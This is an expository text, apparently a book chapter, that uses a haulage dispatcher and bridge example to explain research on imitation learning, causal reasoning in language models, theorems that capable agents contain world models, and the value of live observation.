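A model that learned from the dispatcher's logs faces another problem when it starts choosing routes itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, will correctly predict a prize whenever the expert opens a box. If the model then picks a box at random, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although the chance of one is only half. The paper calls this error a self-delusion.

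The same thing can happen with the bridge. Suppose the firm's model imitates the dispatcher but doesn't observe whether the bridge is open. It picks the long way 18% of the time, as she did. In her logs, the bridge was closed on half of the days when she chose that route. If the model picks "long" and then treats that choice as evidence about the bridge, as if she had made it, its estimate of the chance of a closure rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even though it has received no new information. It will also report a 32.5% chance of late delivery to the customer, when the true chance is 18.5%.

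The error grows if the firm sends several lorries a day and the dispatcher used to choose each one's route separately, with the same probabilities. After picking "long" for the first lorry, the model picks "long" for the second half the time instead of 18% of the time. If it does pick "long" again, its estimate of the chance of a closure rises to 0.9.

Real evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose the bridge is closed, the model sends the first lorry the short way and the lorry arrives late. A late arrival on that route is 7.5 times as likely when the bridge is closed, so the model should raise its estimate of the chance of a closure from 10% to 45%. But the dispatcher was nine times as likely to choose the short way when the bridge was open. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it lowers its estimate to about 8% instead. Each further late lorry on the short way lowers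 the estimate slightly more.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated five-armed gambling machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imaginary expert, who knew which arm was best, pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers built an exact probability model of this expert and let it choose for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When the model treated its past choices as ordinary evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they report. If an arm doesn't pay, the odds that it is the best one should fall to a third. But the model also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull that arm if it were the best, so each failure doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed.

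### The remedy and its conditions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. It should choose its next action from

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ),

where the a's are its past actions and the o's are what it has observed. In practice, this means leaving out the probability that the expert would have chosen those actions, while still learning from their results. Choosing "long" then leaves the chance of a closure at 0.1, and a late arrival on the short way raises it to 45%. With this change, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three gambling runs.

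To apply the remedy, someone must know what causes what. If choosing a route caused the bridge to close, for example because a heavy lorry damaged it, the model would be right to change its estimate after choosing.

A network can also learn to make the correction, but its training needs an expert who can see the hidden variable. The network makes its own choice, the expert then shows what she would have done in that situation, and the network is penalised more the less probability it gave her choice. The dispatcher would have to be present throughout. Her old logs aren't enough, because they don't record what she would have done next if the first lorry had taken a different route. Ortega and colleagues call learning to act from such records alone an open problem, and they think it requires explicit assumptions about the hidden variable.

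The problem disappears if no hidden variable influences both the expert's choices and the results. If there is such a variable but the observations reveal it, the problem is small. For example, if a driver reported on the bridge each morning, the model would have almost nothing left to infer from its own choices.

The remedy prevents false beliefs but can't supply missing information. Before any lorry has returned, a corrected imitator still picks the long way 18% of the time, regardless of the state of the bridge. Its lorries are late 19.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the dispatcher's. Always going the long way would be better than imitating her without her information.

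Ortega and colleagues argue that language models are open to the same error, because they use the text they generate as context for what comes next. Their paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and repeats the claim after the customer corrects it. The researchers didn't measure how often real language models do this. Many developers also train their models on the models' own output, which may reduce the problem.

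### Learning from records of experiments

The strongest reply to these arguments is that people also write about experiments, so a reader can learn what an intervention did. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner that only reads such records can learn the method and run its own experiments.

Their main test used five variables, A to E, connected by a new network of causes in every episode. The learner had five steps in which to experiment, enough to set each variable once and see how the others changed. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, a transformer-based agent took no actions of its own and only learned to imitate an expert that tried every variable in turn and used the results to choose the best action.

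In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was on the most important causal path to E, and the agent had to maximise E. Because the agent's records contained no example of this connection, it had to discover the connection by experiment and then use it.

The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its actions were closer to the best strategy than choices based on correlation or on simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations absent from its training data.

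This result is compatible with both the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records contained interventions, and Ortega and colleagues' argument. Ortega and colleagues' expert knew something the learner couldn't see, so her choices were evidence about a hidden variable, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert had to discover the causes by experiment, and the learner could see the results of every step. The haulage firm's logs are more like the example of the prize and the frog. They would be more useful if the dispatcher couldn't see the bridge and had sent one lorry over it each morning before choosing a route for the rest.

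The agent also had to be able to act when tested. Imitation taught it how to find out which variable influences which, but the answer was different in every episode, and Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the agent could not find it just by observing the variables. The result therefore weakens Sutton's claim that a learner must gain its experience by acting, but only for training. If the firm's model can't send a lorry or ask for a trial, a good strategy for experimenting won't help it find out which route is better today.

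Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text game, the model could change the colour, shape or texture of one of several identical objects, and was then told whether choosing the unusual object earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose among objects that were each unusual in a different way. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could apply this method of testing features to the third one, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

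Explanations also helped when the data couldn't show which feature determined the reward. In another experiment, agents trained on scenes where the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture. But the data were consistent with every explanation, so a false one would presumably have influenced the agents just as much.

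The worlds were small, with few possible actions, and Lampinen and colleagues selected Chinchilla's example games because those examples worked well. They don't claim passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to learn more robust strategies.

### Known causes and new ones

Language models can often answer causal questions correctly because their training data contain the answers. A model can say that smoking causes cancer without analysing any data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this retrieval of familiar causes "level-1" reasoning, as opposed to "level-2" reasoning, which can handle new causal knowledge. It found that models did well on common knowledge but struggled to discover new causes or estimate the size of an effect.

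*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) gave models part of the information about well-known causal graphs, which are standard scientific test problems, and asked them to fill in the rest. The results suggest that tests using these graphs may measure memory rather than causal reasoning.

Removing the subject matter from a test can make recall useless. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables with names such as A and B. Each question gives a set of correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If no unlisted variable affects more than one of them and no effects cancel exactly, then A and B must both cause C.

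According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), earlier language models scored close to random guessing on Corr2Cause. Training on similar questions helped, but even the best model lost much of its accuracy when researchers changed the questions' surface form. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, do better. Poor scores from older models that answered immediately are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

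In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested models on yes-or-no causal questions from CLadder, both as written and with words such as "smoking" and "cancer" replaced by X₁ and X₂. The questions state the relevant probabilities, so a system that worked from them would give the same answers to both versions. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Familiar names | Placeholders |
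|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Among the intervention questions, accuracy fell most on those directly about the effect of a treatment, from 72.0% to 61.3%. It also fell more for stories about vaccines and smoking than for most other subjects. Replacing the names made almost no difference on questions that already used invented words. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 percentage points on the intervention questions. These results suggest that the models relied partly on prior knowledge of the subject.

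Yu and Zhou also argue that a general increase in difficulty can be ruled out because accuracy on association questions did not drop. This is less convincing, because the models already scored about 50% on these yes-or-no questions with familiar names, the same as guessing. Harder questions would not have lowered their accuracy.

In the main comparison, the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out a calculation. Prompts that encouraged more structured reasoning did little to improve accuracy on the questions with placeholders. Accuracy fell much more on two tests of everyday causes, where Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. A person would struggle with those questions too, because the answers depend on what the nouns mean and the text gives no probabilities to use instead.

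### Choosing the experiments

The most demanding recent test, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), let 12 language models collect their own evidence about a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each model could run up to 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find out which of about 25 controls would fix the problem. The names and measurement units were realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so the models could not rely on what they knew about real greenhouses.

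A model passed if its fix achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation of the causes was mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the openly available models each passed in less than 4%.

The success rate depended heavily on the causal structure. The table gives the share of cases in which a model's fix worked, whether or not its explanation was correct.

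| What the right fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a control that improves only the reported result | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Moving a control in the opposite direction to the one the records suggest | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Using two controls together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Fixing two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Treating two subgroups differently and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

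The second row resembles the dispatcher's logs, where the correlation is in the wrong direction. The OpenAI figures come from only 18 attempts for each structure, so 6% is a single success.

Chen and colleagues also traced where investigations failed. Astra and Sol tested a relevant control in the right direction in nearly 90% of cases, but only about half of their investigations tried a complete working fix. The rest usually missed a second control or the right dose. Opus tested the relevant controls in the right direction in only 44% of cases. Across all 12 models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed to recognise a good result.

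A separate set of tasks gave each model the causal question, so it still had to request data but didn't have to work out what to investigate. With their best setups, Opus scored 94% and Gemini 90%, although Gemini almost never repaired a production system. Astra did worse, with a best score of 77%, so the models' ranking depends on which part of the work they have to do.

Some of the failures are due to record-keeping. In the standard test, a model had only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn. Giving Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%. Results also varied between runs. Sol passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same cases on three attempts.

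A simple program found fixes that worked in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for the best model, Astra, although the program was poor at explaining the causes. It tested the controls in order of how strongly each was correlated with the result, then based its recommendations on those experiments rather than on the correlations.

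## What an agent's success shows about its world model

Logs of a dispatcher's choices may not show what would happen if someone else chose the routes. But if an agent already chooses well in many different circumstances, what must it have learned about the world?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby offered an early answer in 1970 with their "good regulator theorem." It shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that did the same thing in every state could qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it for that claim. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against that claim. He thought an intelligent system can respond to what it senses without representing the world internally, because the world is its own best model.

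Since 2024, researchers have proved more informative theorems. These give an observer a way to work out how an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone, if those choices are good enough.

### Where the best choice flips

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision. A utility function scores the result, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, but someone else can intervene on it. They can apply a single intervention or a mixture, which applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.

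They prove that if the agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions determine a causal model of all the variables that influence the score. The model includes the probabilities and a graph of which variables influence which. Their proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

Suppose that floods sometimes close the bridge, and that there is a flood on one day in eleven. The bridge is closed with probability 0.6 during a flood and 0.05 otherwise, so it is still closed on one day in ten overall. As before, a closed bridge delays a lorry by five hours and the detour adds one hour. An observer who doesn't know the 0.6 probability can work it out from the agent's choice of route.

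The observer tells the agent that someone will cause a flood with probability q and otherwise hold the bridge open. The bridge is the better route if q is 0, but the detour is better if q is 1, because the expected delay at the bridge is then 5 × 0.6 = 3 hours. For values in between, the expected delay is 3q hours, and the best choice switches from the bridge to the detour at q = 1/3. The observer sees the agent switch there and calculates the chance of a closure during a flood as 1/(5q) = 0.6.

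A second mixture, of preventing a flood and closing the bridge, reveals the 0.05 in the same way. Since causing or preventing a flood changes the chance of a closure, floods must influence closures. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes.

The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the agent's regret is at most 0.1 hours, it may choose either route when their average times differ by no more than that. It could then switch routes at any q between 0.30 and 0.37, so the observer's estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, although an observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove that, conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

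The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with interventions on every variable that influences the result, including variables it can't observe. The observer must also know the agent's utility function, and no single decision can be best in every environment, because an agent that always made that decision would reveal nothing about its world model. Even then, there are rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much journey times vary but not their average. It would never change the best route for a firm that cares only about the average.

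The assumption that the decision doesn't affect the environment excludes a firm whose own traffic helps to close the bridge. Richens and Everitt say this assumption mainly simplifies the proof, and they expect the result to hold without it. They also defend the assumption that the agent knows which intervention applies. An agent that performs well without this information could also perform well with it, by ignoring it, so it must have learned at least as much. The assumption still matters for the haulage firm, because its model would first have to detect the flood.

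The result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions contain information that observations alone may lack. Together, the two theorems limit what a model can learn from logs. In the earlier example, two worlds produce identical logs, but the long way is slightly better in the first and much worse in the second. A model trained only on those logs would choose the same route in both. If it chose the long way, the share of late lorries in the second world would be 19.5 percentage points higher than necessary. If it chose the short way, the share in the first would be 1.3 points higher than necessary. No training method could avoid both errors without more information or further assumptions.

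### Betting on a crossing

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue long series of goals in one fixed environment. The world model here is a transition model, which gives the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′.

A goal might be to reach the market and then return to the depot. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

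Theorem 1 says that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from such an agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose each attempt to drive a lorry across the bridge succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent must make 25 attempts. Its first action is to commit to an outcome, by turning on the headlights for at most k successful crossings or the hazard lights for more than k. The observer checks which lights the agent chooses for each value of k.

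When k is 22, "more than 22" has a probability of 0.54, so the hazard lights are the better choice. When k is 23, "more than 23" has a probability of 0.27. A perfect agent therefore switches to the headlights at k = 23, and the observer estimates P as (23 − ½)/25 = 0.9. This estimate is exact partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.895 and 0.934.

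Each attempt contains two sub-goals, trying to cross and getting the required result. With the first action, that makes a depth of n = 51. If δ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees errors of at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.9)) = 0.105 for P = 0.5,

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (50 × 0.9)) = 0.021 for P = 0.01.

The second error is smaller, but it is twice the probability of the event. The agent could act as if a one-in-a-hundred event never happened, or as if it happened three times in a hundred. For such an event, the error is guaranteed to be no more than 0.001 only if the agent meets the same standard on goals of depth 22,001. An agent can therefore be good at fairly long tasks without learning how often rare accidents happen.

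Greater depth can compensate for a higher failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) has the same error bounds if it does so on goals up to depth 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that learns to perform a wide range of long tasks must also learn a world model, even if its developers never build one in.

Success at immediate goals does not imply this. Theorem 2 concerns agents that only need to reach a desired state with their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all the actions worked equally well, any choice would be optimal, whether they worked 1% or 99% of the time. An observer therefore can't work out the probabilities, even from a perfect agent's choices. The agent in the 2024 theorem also makes only one decision, but the mixtures in that theorem provide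 known probabilities to compare with the unknown ones.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

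However, these agents already planned with a transition model learned from the random steps. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that uses one, but not that an agent designed without a model would develop one.

### The hard cases that the assumptions exclude

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state at every step. For the haulage firm, this would remove the main problem, because the agent would always see whether the bridge was open. Richens and colleagues say they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

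The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The bridge may open and close with fixed daily probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.09, but the theorem would no longer apply if new repairs made it close more often. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage, such as a collapse that nobody repairs.

Even when the assumptions hold, a transition model may leave out some causal relations. Suppose the agent sees each day whether there is a flood and whether the bridge is closed. It could know the probability of every combination for tomorrow without knowing whether floods cause closures or closures cause floods. An agent that had to adapt to someone preventing a flood would need to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge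 than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The agents in the 2025 theorem always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows them to choose at random, provided δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, while its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

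With N attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,

where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)). For 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.189 for P = 0.5 and 0.087 for P = 0.01, compared with 0.105 and 0.021 for agents that don't choose at random. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be so general. Goals that offer only two alternative sequences are enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average regret. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

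w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

A mistake on a close bet adds little to an agent's regret. In the crossing example, an agent with a regret of 0.1 could choose the worse side 72% of the time when k is 22, but only 16% of the time when k is 23. An observer therefore learns most from bets where one side is clearly better.

From an agent with average regret δ̄ over all the bets, Nayebi recovers a transition model with an average error of at most

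t/√N + δ̄/c,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½. Since c is always less than 1, the second term is larger than δ̄ however long the goals are.

The guarantee is weak in large environments. With 20 states, the probabilities of the next state average 1/20, so estimating zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05. An average regret of 0.05 therefore does not guarantee a more accurate estimate than that. An agent could achieve roughly this regret on long goals by always betting that a transition happens rarely, without learning anything about the environment. The theorem is informative only when the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

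If the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities describe the effects of its actions, but they generally aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions.

The argument has to change when some states are hidden, because the chance of winning a bet is then an average over all the states that fit the agent's observations. Different environments can produce the same observable behaviour, so low regret doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that the memory of an agent with low average regret must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets.

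For example, the chance that the bridge is closed is 64% after two independent reports of a jam and under 1% after two reports of no jam. An agent that bets well on whether the next lorry will get across must remember which pair of reports it received. After a single report, "it will get across" is the better bet whether that report was of a jam or of no jam, so this bet doesn't require the agent to remember the report, though a different bet might. When tasks come from several regimes, such as summer and winter timetables, the agent also needs some internal record of which regime it is in.

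Cifuentes also extends model recovery to partly observed environments, although according to Nayebi the goals must still be fully observed. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that an observer can reset the environment, recreate the same history and test the agent again. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be imperfect, since accepting histories that lead to nearly the same belief state adds only a small, bounded error. Accepting these histories also greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

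The haulage firm would need a simulator to use this method, because nobody can replay this morning on the real bridge. A model that predicts observations may still merge states that lead to the same predictions, such as a closure for a flood and a closure for repairs.

| Result | What the agent observes | What it must do well | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Possibly only some variables, but also which intervention applies | One decision under all mixtures of interventions | An approximate causal model |
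| Richens and colleagues | The complete state | Every goal up to depth n | An approximate transition model |
| Cifuentes | The complete state, with an extension to partial observation | Every goal in a smaller class, possibly with random choices | An approximate transition model |
| Nayebi | The complete state | Bets on transitions, on average | An approximate transition model |
| Nayebi | Part of the state | Bets on future observations, on average | A memory that separates histories that call for different bets |
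| Goyal and Yadav | Part of the state, in an environment with resets | A rich class of goals, optimally | A model that predicts observations |

### From the theorems to language models

The theorems justify inferring a world model from a language model's broad abilities only if the language model succeeds as widely as the theorems require. High scores on ordinary tasks aren't enough. The taxi network trained on shortest paths gave valid routes on 99% of trips, but on only 6% once the researchers forced a detour at one turn in ten.

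The required standard may also be unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. It proposes carefully designed tasks to certify the parts of the world that an agent understands. For the haulage firm, that would mean testing the model on the bridge and the roads around it instead of relying on its general ability.

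The goals in the proofs are also unusual, since few real tasks require anyone to commit to at most 22 successes in 25 attempts at the same crossing. Setting such a goal is close to asking the agent for the probability, so it isn't surprising that an agent that handles it well has learned the probability. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of these goals for each transition, and they suspect that other kinds of task would also work. If everyday tasks were enough, the inference to language models would be much stronger.

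Even an agent that meets the standard might not contain a world model in the sense probing researchers use. For example, a program could store a list of first actions for the 25 attempts, with the hazard lights for every k up to 22 and the headlights from 23. An observer could recover the 0.9 from this list, although the number appears nowhere in the program. Li and colleagues deny that a stored table of noughts-and-crosses moves is a model of the game, and would presumably say the same of this list. Richens and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour contain the information, and don't claim to show that the agent uses a model to plan.

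The argument that a capable agent's activations must encode the transition model, because its choices depend on them, holds only for the activations across all goals taken together. An observer needs the agent's answers to many different goals to recover the model, but the activations for one prompt need only determine one answer, so a probe might find no transition model in them. The theorems therefore can't replace probes and activation edits, which show what a network represents on a particular input.

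Richens and colleagues argue that expecting an agent to adapt correctly when someone edits its internal model is close to assuming that it already has a causal world model, so using activation edits as evidence of one could be circular. It would be circular if researchers assumed that the agent would adapt, but in the Othello experiments they measured whether it did. The edits could have failed, as edits to gpt-oss's beliefs about poker hands mostly did.

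The betting method might still help with language models whose activations are private. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs even when they are wrong. But Sobotka and colleagues' models often failed to act on the information in their activations and preferred the letter A whatever it stood for. If "A" meant "at most k successes", this preference would make a model switch to that bet too early, and the observer would underestimate the probability. An experimenter could detect this bias by swapping the labels, but would still have to establish that the model's choices follow its beliefs.

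Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. Suppose the haulage firm has only asked that loads arrive by evening, and the detour always gets them there in time. A model that sends every lorry by the detour would have a perfect record without having learned how often the bridge closes. If roadworks then blocked the detour, the firm could not tell from that record whether the model could decide when to risk the bridge.

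## What live observation and action add

The firm would have less to worry about if its model could check the bridge before every departure. A third view of language models holds that they are limited mainly by the information they receive, and that a model that can observe and act doesn't need to represent the whole world internally.

The view is strongest for local conditions such as this morning's closure, which one glance at the bridge reveals. The glance doesn't have to convey much, either. At the earlier daily probabilities, 0.01 for closing and 0.09 for reopening, someone who knows yesterday's state lacks, on average, only

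0.9 H(0.01) + 0.1 H(0.09) = 0.12 bits

of information about today's. A model with live access, meaning that it can observe a system or act on it during the task, could keep up with the bridge on very little data. Training on text would only have to teach it general things, such as where to look and what a lowered barrier means.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, came to this view by building mobile robots. Earlier robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them and planned a route inside the model. They were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. One of them, the Cart, failed because shadows moved with the sun and confused its estimate of its position.

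Brooks's first robot kept checking its sensors instead of relying on an internal world model. He summarized the lesson as "The world is its own best model," and reports that the robot outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation.

Brooks's robots could store some information about the past, but they had no central model of their surroundings, because Brooks thought a complete one was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, records that critics often mistook this for a rejection of all internal representation.

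He also described a program called Pengi, which represented "the bee that is chasing me now" without keeping track of which bee it was. The haulage firm's model could represent "the bridge this lorry will cross next" in the same way and look up that bridge's state when needed, so it wouldn't need a record of every bridge in the country.

Brooks developed his method for robots that had to avoid collisions among people, where whatever mattered was usually within sensor range. But a dispatcher has to choose a route long before the driver can see the bridge. Brooks believed his approach would eventually explain human thought too, but he called this an empirical question.

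### What a look at the bridge is worth

The dispatcher's figures give a value for looking. Without any information about the day, the firm's best fixed order was to send every lorry the long way, which made 18.5% of them late. A model that checks the bridge first can use the short way when the bridge is open and the long way when it is closed. The share of late lorries is then

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.158.

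Checking prevents 27 late deliveries in every 1,000. If a late delivery costs the firm £100, the check is worth up to £2.70 per lorry. The whole gain comes from days when the bridge is open, because a firm that can't check already uses the long way when the bridge is closed.

A report also stays useful for a while. If p is the chance that the bridge is closed, the two routes are equally good when

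0.12 + 0.78p = 0.15 + 0.35p,

which gives p = 0.07. After a report that the bridge is open, the chance of a closure drifts back towards 10% and passes 7% between the 11th and 12th days. The short way is therefore better for 11 days, and then the long way is better again. After a report of a closure, the chance never falls below 10%, so the firm should stay on the long way until somebody reports that the bridge is open.

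Checking once a week gives the firm nearly two thirds of the improvement it would get from checking daily, with a seventh as many checks. If it relies on each weekly report until the next one, 16.8% of lorries are late on average.

But these calculations also require general knowledge of how often the bridge closes, how quickly its state changes and how each route performs when someone imposes it. The dispatcher's logs alone can't establish how a route performs when imposed. Observing the bridge provides its state today, but the model needs the general knowledge to determine when to check again.

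### A limit on the value of feedback

Control theory has a general result about how much a controller can gain by looking. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, which observes it first. They measure success by how much of the uncertainty about a system's state X the controller removes. If C is the state of the controller, which determines its action, then

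ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C).

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that closed-loop control removes. The first term on the right is the most that open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, can remove. The second is the information the controller has about the system. Each bit of that information can therefore add at most one bit to the open-loop maximum.

Their simplest example can be restated with a swing bridge, which lets either lorries or ships through. Suppose both positions are equally likely and the operator has one button, which switches the bridge to the other position. An operator who can't see the bridge can press the button or leave it alone, but one bit of uncertainty about the position remains either way. An operator who can see it can press the button only when the bridge is set for ships, so that it always ends up set for lorries. One bit of information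 then removes one bit of uncertainty. If the operator had a lever that always set the bridge for lorries, they wouldn't need to look.

Now suppose the operator misreads the position 10% of the time. The bridge then ends up in the wrong position equally often, which leaves H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator has removed 0.53 bits, the same amount of information as the view provides.

A controller can also waste its information. If the bridge was already set for lorries nine times in ten, the same view would still provide 0.21 bits, but an operator who acted on every reading would leave the bridge in the wrong position one time in ten, as often as one who did nothing.

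As Touchette and Lloyd make explicit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, ΔH_open^max is the largest entropy reduction that blind control could achieve from any starting distribution, and the system's actual starting distribution may allow much less. People sometimes summarise the theorem as saying that feedback beats blind control by at most the information gathered, which is true only if "blind control" means this maximum.

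For example, suppose a firm's lorry is equally likely to be in any of four yards, two north of the river and two south. One order brings a lorry from either northern yard to the depot, another does the same for the southern yards, and neither moves a lorry that is anywhere else. A blind order, given without any information about where the lorry is, removes only 0.5 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about its location. If the firm knows which side of the river the lorry is on, it can give the right order and remove all 2 bits. With that one bit of information, the firm removes 1.5 bits more than it could with the best blind order.

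The theorem still holds, because a blind order can remove more uncertainty from a different starting distribution. If the lorry is equally likely to be in either northern yard or already at the depot, the first order removes 1.58 bits. A controller with one bit of information can therefore remove at most 2.58 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow. If the errors double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one new bit per step to stop the uncertainty from increasing. A single observation, however accurate, therefore allows control for only a short time.

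*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes the theorem as a limit on a single action and points to similar results for repeated actions. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), other researchers have extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. The original version uses only entropy, which doesn't measure whether the final state is a good one. For example, there is no uncertainty about the position of a bridge that has rusted shut, even though no lorry can cross it.

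### Finding the rules by acting

Besides checking the state of a system it already understands, a model might use live access to learn how an unfamiliar one works. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with turn-based games that have no instructions or stated objective. The player has to explore to work out how its actions change the game and what counts as success.

A model receives a text version of each frame and the number of the level it has reached. Testers score how efficiently it uses actions compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a level after a long search scores lower than one that finishes it directly. The model doesn't see this score or know how the testers calculate it.

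Buntz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported little change for the next models. By September, ARC Prize's own tests had given GPT-6 Astra scores of both 62.7% and 99.9%.

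The difference comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information is kept between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

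| Model | Games | ARC Prize's standard or official harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch tests | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private set | 0.43% | Not reported |
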